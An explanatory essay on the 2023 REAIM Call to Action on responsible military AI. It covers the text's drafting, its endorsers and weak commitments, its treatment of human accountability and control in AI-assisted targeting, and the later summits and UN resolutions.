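# The REAIM 2023 Call to Action on military AI: what it says, what it asks for and what it leaves out

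## What is the Call to Action, and who agreed to it?

The REAIM Call to Action is a short statement on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced it in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the end of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The official list of endorsers has 57 names, including the United States and China. Endorsing the statement declares political support for it but is not legally binding.

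The document is four pages long, with an unnumbered preamble and 25 numbered paragraphs. In the preamble and paragraphs 1 to 16, the endorsers mostly acknowledge and affirm points such as that AI brings militaries both opportunities and risks (paragraph 1) and that nobody can fully anticipate its effects (paragraph 3). Paragraphs 17 to 25, under the heading "Our call to action", contain most of the requests to states, companies and researchers. But paragraph 16 already includes an invitation to companies and academics to join the discussion, and paragraph 6 contains one of the text's few promises, to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions.

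### The debate before the summit

For about ten years before 2023, governments discussed military AI almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Boulanin describes how narrow that debate was in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter of the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The debate took place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from the early 1980s that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. The treaty's group of governmental experts meets in Geneva, usually with some 200 people attending, most of them officials.

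The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In 2019 it produced eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, but they are not legally binding. By the time of the summit it had made little headway towards a ban, according to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an analysis by Vestner and François-Blouin published in Just Security a month later.

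"Responsible AI" developed separately, in defence ministries. It means that armed forces may adopt AI provided that people develop and use it lawfully, safely and accountably. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense published ethical principles for all its uses of AI, not only weapons. They cover responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO followed in 2021 with its own principles, which all 30 allies at the time accepted. Vestner and François-Blouin call these the first multinational policy framework on the subject. Unlike the debate over a weapons ban, the debate over responsible AI takes adoption as given and concerns its conditions. Governments do not agree on the exact conditions, and not everyone accepts the premise. At the summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the approach could prevent ethically problematic uses at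 all, as Just Security reported.

### How the Netherlands came to host it

The summit grew out of a Dutch parliamentary motion for binding rules, a much stronger measure than the Call to Action. In April 2019, the member of parliament Sven Koopmans and several colleagues tabled the motion about cheap new weapons that could kill on an enormous scale and that no non-proliferation treaty covered. *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s.* (2019) called on the government to press, with like-minded countries, for the broadest and most far-reaching treaty it could get, or for other binding rules.

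The government first announced a conference in 2021, though Boulanin gives that year for parliament's mandate. The announcement came in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2021). Ben Knapen, then foreign minister, chose AI because it was among the most disruptive technologies and had many military uses. He wanted a concrete step towards international agreement on norms for military AI, based on existing law, which was a softer aim than the motion's. The letter also shows concern for the country's technological edge and for a level playing field for Dutch companies.

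Hoekstra and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, set the conference's scope in a July 2022 letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022). It would cover the use of force and the preparation and decisions that lead up to it. This included weapons, data analysis and decision-support systems, which recommend actions while a person formally decides. The ministers added that they did not intend to take decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. In January 2023, in Rijksoverheid's *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023), they told parliament that they wanted an agreed final declaration and that South Korea had accepted their request to co-host. They also wanted companies and universities to take part, since most AI development happens in the civilian sector.

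In less than four years, a motion for binding rules on potential weapons of mass destruction had become a plan for a declaration on responsible AI. The government nonetheless held that the summit carried out the motion. Part of its reasoning appears in an internal memo of April 2023, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), in which officials wrote that binding agreements make sense only if enough countries support them and that the Call could be a first step. The two ministers gave a similar answer when a member of parliament asked why they had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. In the published exchange, Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023), they replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach and doubted that a treaty without the major military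 powers would work. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a broad group of countries, but it leaves the motion's request for binding rules unmet.

### Two days in The Hague

The summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023 and had two tracks, one of which was open. The Dutch government counted about 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries, while Boulanin gives a figure of 2,500. Outside institutions ran most of the sessions, on subjects from drone swarms to AI in nuclear command. According to Just Security, participants discussed human-machine teaming and meaningful human control the most. There was also an academic forum, a simulation game for students and a hall where companies demonstrated their products.

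The other track was a closed round-table meeting on the second day between delegations from about 80 states, many of them led by ministers. The Call to Action came out of this track. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) said that of the 2,000 people at the conference, politicians certainly knew the least about AI.

Later accounts sometimes confuse the Call with several other announcements made on the same day. The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, a separate text that does not refer to the Call. South Korea offered to host the next summit. The Dutch government announced a Global Commission to advise on definitions and governance. Boulanin mistakenly describes the Commission as the key element of the Call, but it does not appear in the Call's preamble or its 25 paragraphs. The Government of the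 Netherlands (2023) presented the Commission under a separate heading in its news item of 16 February.

### Who wrote the text

The Dutch government led the process and negotiated with a limited group of states. In the Tweede Kamer letter of July 2022, the ministers wrote that they had begun more detailed talks with 17 countries about the political outcome. The Netherlands then presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly that year and held regional consultations with states, exchanges with industry and an interdisciplinary expert workshop. In June 2023, the ministers wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) that the Call was based on a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions, and that it also reflected conversations with companies, academics and civil society.

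Boulanin, who attended the summit, reports that some state representatives disagreed. They complained that only a limited group of mainly Western states had taken part in the drafting, and that the others received the final text too late for some of them to study it properly. The two accounts can both be true. A group of 17 can include a country from every region and still be mostly Western, and the ministers did not name its members in either letter. RSIS (2023), a Singapore research school, states that more than 50 states "drafted and endorsed" the Call, which does not fit the record. More than 50 endorsed it, but far fewer seem to have helped draft it.

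### How many endorsed it

Reported counts of the countries that endorsed the Call range from "more than 50" to "more than 60", and most of them come from the same government. Hoekstra told the closing event that more than 60 countries had endorsed it, and Sterling (2023) reported the same figure for Reuters in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. By April the ministers were writing "almost 60" in their answers to parliament, and in June they wrote "more than 50".

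The best figure is 57, the number of names on the list that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published. Just Security and Boulanin give the same number. One of the names is Palestine, which the Netherlands did not then recognise as a state, so "57 countries and territories" would be more precise. None of the ministers' letters explains why Hoekstra's total was higher. Boulanin passes on another complaint, that the organisers listed states as endorsers unless they opted out. Hoekstra's total may therefore date from before some delegations asked to come off the list, but this is a guess, and he may have rounded up.

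Paragraph 25 leaves the Call open to newcomers, and in the June letter the ministers promised to keep working with countries that had not yet been able to join. These sources don't show that any of those countries joined later in 2023.

The list is broad but uneven. It includes four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, 27 of the 30 countries then in NATO and 24 of the 27 members of the European Union. It includes only four African countries (Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe) and three Latin American countries (Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador).

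### Who stayed out, and why

Russia is not on the official list of endorsers, although some encyclopedia text says it endorsed the Call. The organisers had not invited it, following its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine did not attend. Israel, India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the Call. Austria is not on the list either.

Few reasons for not endorsing the call are documented. In their June 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the ministers mentioned only "various considerations". Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, suggested that Israel feared the commitment would put it at a disadvantage against its enemies, but did not attribute this to any official. For the other countries, the closest thing to an explanation is the complaints about late circulation and narrow drafting, which Boulanin does not link to particular countries.

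Just Security asks whether Brazil, South Africa and Austria held back because they wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons and saw the Call as a distraction, but it leaves the question open. Chile's case counts against a simple version of this explanation, since Chile endorsed the Call even though it had joined Brazil and Mexico in 2021 in proposing elements for rules on autonomous weapons at the CCW. Some states' positions also changed later. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Austria and Ukraine among the endorsers of the 2026 summit's outcome, but not the United States or China.

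Of the endorsements in 2023, the Dutch government advertised China's and America's most. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands and the head of its delegation, urged governments in The Hague to work through the United Nations and to reject the use of AI in pursuit of total military superiority. The state broadcaster CGTN (2023) added that China opposed artificial barriers to science and technology, which seems to refer to American export controls. SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance* reports that Tan also pointed to two position papers that China had already submitted to the UN, one on regulating military uses of AI and one on the ethical governance of AI. China did not have to give up any of these positions to endorse the Call.

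### What "non-binding" means here

The Call has no signature clause and no provision for ratification or entry into force, and it sets up no body to collect reports or check compliance. With a treaty, by contrast, governments normally sign and then ratify the text, often after a vote in parliament, and once it is in force the other parties can hold them to it in law. Journalists wrote that countries had "signed" the Call, but the public record of an endorsement is a name on a Dutch government web page. If the account of the opt-out procedure is right, a state could be listed there without taking any action.

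Ynetnews is therefore also misleading when it says that Israel preferred not to be bound by "these regulations", since the Call would not have bound it. The preamble stresses that military AI must comply fully with international legal obligations, but states already have those obligations, above all under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians among other things. These obligations apply to Israel, India and Russia as well as to the 57.

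An endorser does take on a political commitment, which other governments and its own parliament can quote back at it. The Dutch ministers described this as a commitment to a process that should lead to responsible use. The Call to Action has no enforcement mechanism, and Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, thought it did too little. Dorsey told Reuters that states could develop military AI however they saw fit so long as they could call it responsible, and asked: "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" Hoekstra had told the closing event that the summit's work was different from traditional arms control and that AI was much more a matter of managing risk.

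## What does the text say about opportunities, risks and human responsibility?

Hoekstra called the summit's work risk management, and the first half of the Call fits that description. It assumes that armed forces will use AI, lists the benefits the endorsers hope for and the risks that worry them, and then discusses the people who will be accountable for the results.

### What the endorsers hope for

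The REAIM Call to Action says in its preamble that AI lets armed forces use "previously unimaginable quantities of data" and improves decision-making. In paragraph 2, it also recognises that some applications could reduce the risk of harm to civilians and to civilian objects, such as homes and schools.

The claim about data is the easiest to support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors and helps to identify targets. With twenty people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This saved a lot of labour, but it doesn't show that the decisions were any better.

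The evidence on civilian harm is mixed. Kahn and colleagues give one case in which trusting a machine would have saved lives. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the output of the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Some commentators also expect AI to improve estimates of collateral damage, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*).

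Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early targeting AI reduced harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, but the number of strikes that used the software is still secret, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the rise. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was inside.

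### What worries them

The preamble lists concerns that AI systems may be unreliable, that the role of humans is unsettled, that liability is unclear, and that AI may have unintended consequences or cause unintended escalation. Escalation could happen if, for example, a system misclassified an exercise as an attack and officers responded with force.

The endorsers are more direct about the benefits than about these dangers. They write that AI "offers great opportunities", but that "there are concerns worldwide" about its risks, which leaves unclear how far they share those concerns. They do accept that there are risks, many of which they can't yet foresee.

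In paragraph 3, the endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the effects of bringing AI into armed forces. This is an unusual admission from 57 governments, many of which are buying the technology. The surrounding paragraphs are mostly about further study, rather than holding back where the stakes are highest. Paragraph 4 is about improving knowledge, including "myth busting", and paragraph 5 is about recognising existing work on principles and national strategies. In paragraph 7, the endorsers recognise the need to assess risks separately for different techniques and military settings. That is sensible, since software that schedules truck repairs and software that nominates targets can fail with very different results. But the paragraph does not name any application as too risky to use.

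### Too late or too early

The Call to Action warns in paragraph 8 that armed forces may be at a military disadvantage if they do not adopt AI "in a timely manner". It also warns that adopting AI prematurely, without enough research, testing and assurance (evidence that a system works as intended), may cause inadvertent harm.

Paragraph 8 warns against adopting military AI too late or too early. Both dangers are plausible, and avoiding one can make the other more likely, so a government needs some way to choose between them. The paragraph doesn't provide one, because it leaves "timely" and "sufficient" undefined and does not rank the two dangers. Its only proposed action is to exchange more lessons on reducing risk.

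An armed force that waits bears the disadvantage itself, while much of the harm from a system rushed into use would fall on civilians, often in another country. This gives defence ministries an obvious reason to favour speed.

Paragraph 8 leaves enough room for the Pentagon to quote its first half and for campaigners against AI targeting to quote its second. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In June 2026, a group of organisations and individuals demanded in APC's *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* that companies and states stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They argue that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm. If they are right, no amount of testing would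 be sufficient today.

### Answering for a decision and controlling it

In paragraph 6, the endorsers note that AI can shape decisions, and write that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for them. People who are accountable for a decision have to answer for it, usually afterwards, by explaining it and taking the blame if it was wrong. This is different from control, which is the ability to change a decision beforehand and requires information, time and the authority to refuse. Someone can be accountable without having control, as when a ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep.

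In paragraph 6, the endorsers promise accountability, but the word "control" does not appear in the Call. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) quotes an old IBM training manual's maxim that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The endorsers adopted something like the maxim's point about accountability but left out its ban on computers making management decisions.

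At a September 2026 congressional hearing that Oliverio covered, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", she said. That person is still formally responsible. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a November 2026 paper on crisis technologies, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the operator nearest the machine can take the blame for a failure of the wider system.

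Paragraph 6 can be read more generously. A common view in philosophy is that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood enough of what was happening. If so, a promise to keep people responsible already includes some promise of control. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment which suggests that people's own sense of responsibility works in much the same way. In it, 274 volunteers supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with six possible actions each time. For some volunteers, an AI system blocked all but four, two or one of the actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. Those left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but having two options instead of six made no significant difference.

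The volunteers whom the AI left with only one action also made the best decisions, because that action was the right one. Taking away choice can therefore improve results while weakening the responsibility that oversight is meant to preserve. The study measured how responsible laypeople felt, not whether a court or a commander would hold them responsible. The endorsers may have had the generous reading of paragraph 6 in mind, but they did not write it down, and a state that wants no more than a name on each approval can read the paragraph as asking only for that.

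Paragraph 12 comes closer to addressing human control. The endorsers "reiterate the importance" of appropriate safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The paragraph covers AI systems in general, so it is broader than some national rules. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, for example, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

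But the clause on human limitations can support two opposite policies. Because people are slow and get tired, an army might slow its systems down or hire more reviewers. Or it might decide that human review can't achieve much and rely more on the machine. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed. Summers wants allied governments to redesign oversight and to agree now on which judgments must stay human, a list that paragraph 12 does not include.

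Paragraph 13 says military personnel who use AI should "sufficiently understand" how a system behaves, what its limits are and how biased data may distort its output. It says this requires research and training on how people rely on AI, "to avoid an undesirable effect". This probably refers to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which the American Political Declaration names in its provision on training.

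### How strong the verbs are

Almost every paragraph opens with a verb that determines how much the endorsers commit to. These verbs rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest.

| Wording | Paragraphs | What an endorser does by agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| "acknowledge", "recognise", "note", "realise" | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, and the openings of 6 and 8 | Accepts that something is true |
| "see a need", "reiterate the importance" | 4, 12 and the end of 8 | Agrees that something matters |
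| "should" | 10 and 13 | Accepts a standard of behaviour without promising to meet it |
| "we will work to ensure" | 6 | Promises to try |

The ranking is approximate. In paragraph 13, for instance, "should" follows "recognise", which softens it. The endorsers also "strive" to keep engaging with stakeholders (11) and commit themselves to further dialogue (17), but those are promises to talk. Paragraph 6 comes closest to a commitment on how armed forces will behave.

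The Call's strongest sentence on conduct, in paragraph 6, commits endorsers only to "work to ensure" that humans are accountable. Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct, where a party must try to bring something about, from obligations of result, where it must succeed. The Call creates no legal obligation of either kind, but "work to ensure" resembles an obligation of conduct. If the endorsers had written "will ensure", a single attack for which nobody answered would have shown that a government had broken its commitment. Under the actual wording, the government could point to a training course or a review of its procedures as evidence that it had worked on the problem. Paragraph 6 sets no minimum effort and does not identify which humans must answer. Just Security called the Call as a whole "prudent in terms of commitment", and paragraph 6 fits that description.

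### Data and the stages before use

Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends largely on what happens long before the review. In paragraph 10, the endorsers affirm that armed forces should handle data for AI systems lawfully, from collection to deletion, and that rules for data protection and data quality should be in place "from the early design phase onwards". In paragraph 11, they accept that they must pay close attention to every stage of development, deployment and use, because military decisions are spread over many people and AI systems are complex. Blanchard and Bruun describe the resulting difficulty as the "many hands problem", in which so many people's choices shape a system's behaviour that it is hard to trace a failure to any of them.

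An American strike in Iran shows why the data matters. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. According to news reports, AI systems played a part in the operation, though the Defense Department had issued no official statement by mid-July. Woodcock and Dorsey (the lawyer who criticised the Call in 2023) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that AI did not necessarily create the error. Analysts had reportedly known for years that the entries for Minab in a military target database were out of date. On their account, AI turned old information into attacks faster and left less opportunity to check it.

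If that is right, the failure falls under paragraph 10, which covers data quality both during and after the design phase. But the paragraph sets no interval for checking old records. The Americans reportedly had a stricter rule that required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but a former analyst says they fell far behind. More precise wording in the Call would have helped only if someone had enforced it.

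### A hypothetical case: 90 targets an hour

Suppose an army's decision-support system proposes 90 targets an hour to a single reviewer, who must approve or reject each one. That leaves 40 seconds per target, without breaks. This pace is plausible. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) puts AI-generated targets in the Iran war at roughly 1,000 a day, or about 42 an hour across the entire campaign. Woodcock and Dorsey cite an American ambition of up to 1,000 an hour, which would occupy eleven reviewers at the pace above. Reports of real cases call for some caution, though, because Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets from a system called Lavender were probably wrong.

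Under paragraph 6, the army should be working to ensure that someone answers for each decision. It could record the reviewer's name beside every approval. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* proposes a more useful record, a log of what the operator could see at the time. Paragraph 6 does not require such a log, and it does not settle whether the reviewer or the commander who chose the pace should answer for a mistake.

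Paragraph 8 raises the question of whether the army tested the system enough before using it. If 95% of its proposals were correct in tests, the reviewer would face four or five wrong ones an hour. Paragraph 8 has no threshold for deciding whether that is acceptable, and the army could reply that a slower pace would put it at a disadvantage.

Under paragraph 10, the army should have a way to keep its target data accurate. A good procedure would flag a six-year-old record for a building before the system proposes the building as a target. But paragraph 10 does not set a maximum age for records or require that the reviewer see a record's date.

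Paragraph 12 is the most directly relevant to the 40 seconds. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. The policy question can depend on how an ally or a local community would react, and no fixed rule settles it. A lone reviewer would have to consider both questions in under a minute. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can together reduce oversight to passive approval, so that a decision-support system works in practice like an autonomous weapon.

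Experiments give this worry some support, though less than one might expect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people viewed pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own.

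The system's help raised people's accuracy from 65% to 79%, and they changed their answers more often after two seconds than after ten. But when the system was wrong, its answer made them less accurate at every speed. Hua and colleagues had expected people under more pressure to accept more of its errors, but found no significant increase. The system made only two errors at each speed, too few to tell whether pressure has that effect.

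*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in about 7% of cases and signs that time pressure made it more severe. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A reviewer in the eighth hour of a shift faces both kinds of "constraints in time and capacities", but paragraph 12 sets no limit on the number of reviews per hour or the length of a shift.

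Under paragraph 13, the reviewer should understand the system and its weaknesses, and research on this is more encouraging. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds, then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of being misled by it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but their design can't prove it. The cadets also completed only ten rounds each, and formed their own opinion before they saw the advice. The reviewer in the example sees the machine's proposal first and has hundreds more to review, so may be misled more often than the cadets were.

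Training can't give reviewers the time they lack, either. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* lists training, time, authority and institutional support as the things people need to evaluate AI recommendations properly. Paragraph 13 covers training and paragraph 12 mentions time, but none of the five paragraphs gives the reviewer the authority to slow the system down.

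The army could add reviewers or cut the rate to 30 targets an hour, which would allow two minutes for each. It could also change nothing and still claim to respect all five paragraphs. The existing law that the preamble invokes sets a firmer limit. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Forty seconds may well be too short for that. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once armies get used to such a pace, they will also come to regard less verification as feasible.

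## What does it ask states, companies and researchers to do, and have they done it?

In paragraphs 9 and 14 to 25, the endorsers ask governments, companies and researchers to work out much of the detail that the other paragraphs leave open. Governments have continued the dialogue, which was the easiest request to meet. Several have also written national frameworks, though it is hard to attribute these to the Call. There is little public evidence that companies have shared their practices.

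### The requests

| Who | What the endorsers ask of them | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| States | Develop national frameworks, strategies and principles | 19 |
| States | Build knowledge through research and training, and exchange good practices and lessons learnt | 14, 18 |
| States | Take part in exchanges from which all states, "especially developing countries", can benefit | 15 |
| Companies | Support responsible use, and share their practices and policies | 14, 23 |
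| Researchers | Study the effects of rapid adoption, especially on human-machine teaming (people and AI systems sharing a task), and propose practical solutions | 21, 22 |
| Everyone | Exchange information and continue the dialogue | 9, 16, 17, 24 |
| Everyone | Join the Call | 25 |

In the REAIM Call to Action, the endorsing states "invite" states to write frameworks but "call on" companies to support responsible use, a firmer verb than they use for themselves. They then soften the request to companies by asking them to share practices "bearing in mind national security considerations and restrictions on commercial proprietary information". The most useful things a military supplier could share, such as test results and failure rates, are often both secret and proprietary.

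None of the requests comes with a deadline, a measure of success or a duty to report. A government could satisfy paragraph 19 with either a page of principles or detailed rules on testing and procurement. In paragraph 21, the endorsers "support" more research but don't promise any money for it.

### Teeratanabodee's critique

A month after the summit, Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, identified three weaknesses in the Call to Action. The first was the lack of concrete plans. Inviting states to cooperate or develop strategies might be too weak for such an urgent subject. The organisers already knew that a second summit would follow in South Korea, so they could have asked each participating government for a roadmap towards responsible military AI and used that summit to check progress.

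Teeratanabodee's second complaint was that the Call treats very different uses of AI alike, when rules for "killer robots" should differ from rules for logistics software because the possible harm to civilians differs. The endorsers acknowledge such differences but make the same requests for all uses.

The third complaint was that companies, civil society and academia had no part in discussing or drafting the document, even though the endorsers stress in paragraph 9 that these groups must all collaborate. Companies could have said which plans were feasible, and non-governmental organisations could have raised human rights problems that officials missed. The Dutch ministers said the text reflected conversations with such groups, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint, since being consulted is different from helping to write. If Boulanin is right that few states took part in the drafting,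 most governments could make the same complaint.

One argument for a modest text is that it could win endorsers as far apart as the United States and China. No later REAIM text has had both countries' endorsement. Teeratanabodee partly agrees, writing that even non-binding agreements are difficult to reach in a limited time.

It is a good reply to anyone who wanted the Call to restrict particular weapons. It is a weaker reply to the proposal for roadmaps, which would have restricted nothing and let each government choose its own plan. Some governments might still have refused, but there is no public evidence that the organisers tried. The reply also has little bearing on whether companies and campaigners should have seen a draft.

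The later texts only partly follow Teeratanabodee's advice. The REAIM *Pathways to Action*, the outcome text of the 2026 summit in A Coruña, treats decision-support systems separately and lists specific measures, such as audit trails and incident reporting. It still sets no dates and describes REAIM as "State-led".

### Have states written national frameworks?

Some endorsers had already done what paragraph 19 calls for when they endorsed it. France's defence ministry set out an AI strategy in 2019, the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020, and Britain published a defence AI strategy in June 2022.

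Other policies followed the Call, but timing alone doesn't show whether the Call caused them. Japan, which endorsed the Call, issued its defence ministry's first basic policy on AI in July 2024. But India, which had not endorsed it, launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces that October. Both governments had other reasons to act, including the war in Ukraine and the rapid progress of commercial AI. Better evidence of the Call's influence would be an official who credits it or an earlier plan that changed because of it.

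The Call does not assign anyone to count these frameworks. A rough substitute is the number of governments that have sent the United Nations their views on military AI. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, a report based on the views of states and other groups. Only 31 of the 193 member states contributed. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that a similar request about autonomous weapons drew 73 a year earlier. They suggest that states have more capacity to discuss autonomous weapons, or at least more developed views on them. This is weak evidence about frameworks, because a government can have a policy and not reply, but it suggests that many states are still at an early stage.

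Three years after The Hague, the endorsers at A Coruña declared themselves "convinced that the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles from the earlier summits. They encouraged each state to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. They also called for capacity-building in developing countries and recognised "existing asymmetries" between states, so the problem in paragraph 15 remained.

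A framework doesn't guarantee that a government will show restraint under financial and competitive pressure. Britain already had a four-year-old defence AI strategy when it gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs in August 2026, which lets it train military systems on battlefield data. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain's *Defence Investment Plan* also allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to invest in mandatory testing and in transparency about how it uses the technology. They warn that rapid investment without such measures may undermine the security it is meant to provide.

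### The later summits

The endorsers committed in paragraph 17 to "continuing the global dialogue", and they have held two more summits. Support for the outcome texts rose slightly and then fell.

| Summit | Outcome text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
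| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 40 later that month | No | No |

Nearly 100 countries, including China, took part in Seoul, according to AFP's report in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Blueprint was bolder than the Call on at least one point, because it included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, yet it attracted more endorsers. That counts against a simple version of the argument that only a modest text can win wide support, although China endorsed the Call and not the Blueprint.

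The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed the Pathways on the day, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. RSIS (2026), which counted a little later, puts the number at 40. The United States and China attended, but neither endorsed the text. Both sent much smaller delegations than they had sent to Seoul, according to CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

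Neither the United States nor China appears to have given a public reason for opting out of the joint declaration. Attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). That may explain why some allies held back, but it explains less about the US decision and almost nothing about China's.

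The best clue to the American position is a vote at the United Nations three months earlier. The United States had supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, opposed a similar one in November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the new text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The change of government probably explains the switch better than any change in the wording, so a vaguer text at A Coruña might not have won back American support.

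China's position is harder to interpret. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs favoured seeking consensus on the regulation of military AI through dialogue and cooperation. China's ambassador had already said at The Hague that countries should work through the UN. China may simply prefer the UN to a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started, but this is a guess.

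### The move to the United Nations

The dialogue has grown most at the UN, where every state has a vote. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, after discussions in smaller groups outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, proposed the resolution. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* traces it to those summits. This link is much clearer than any between the Call and a national framework, though the influence comes from the whole REAIM process rather than from the Call's wording.

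The resolution, 79/239, asked the secretary-general to collect the views described above. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). North Korea and Russia voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024.

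The UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained. Bruun and colleagues list Austria, Brazil and Ukraine among the co-sponsors, none of which had endorsed the Call in 2023. The UN process has therefore gained the support of countries that the first summit did not, but has lost that of the United States.

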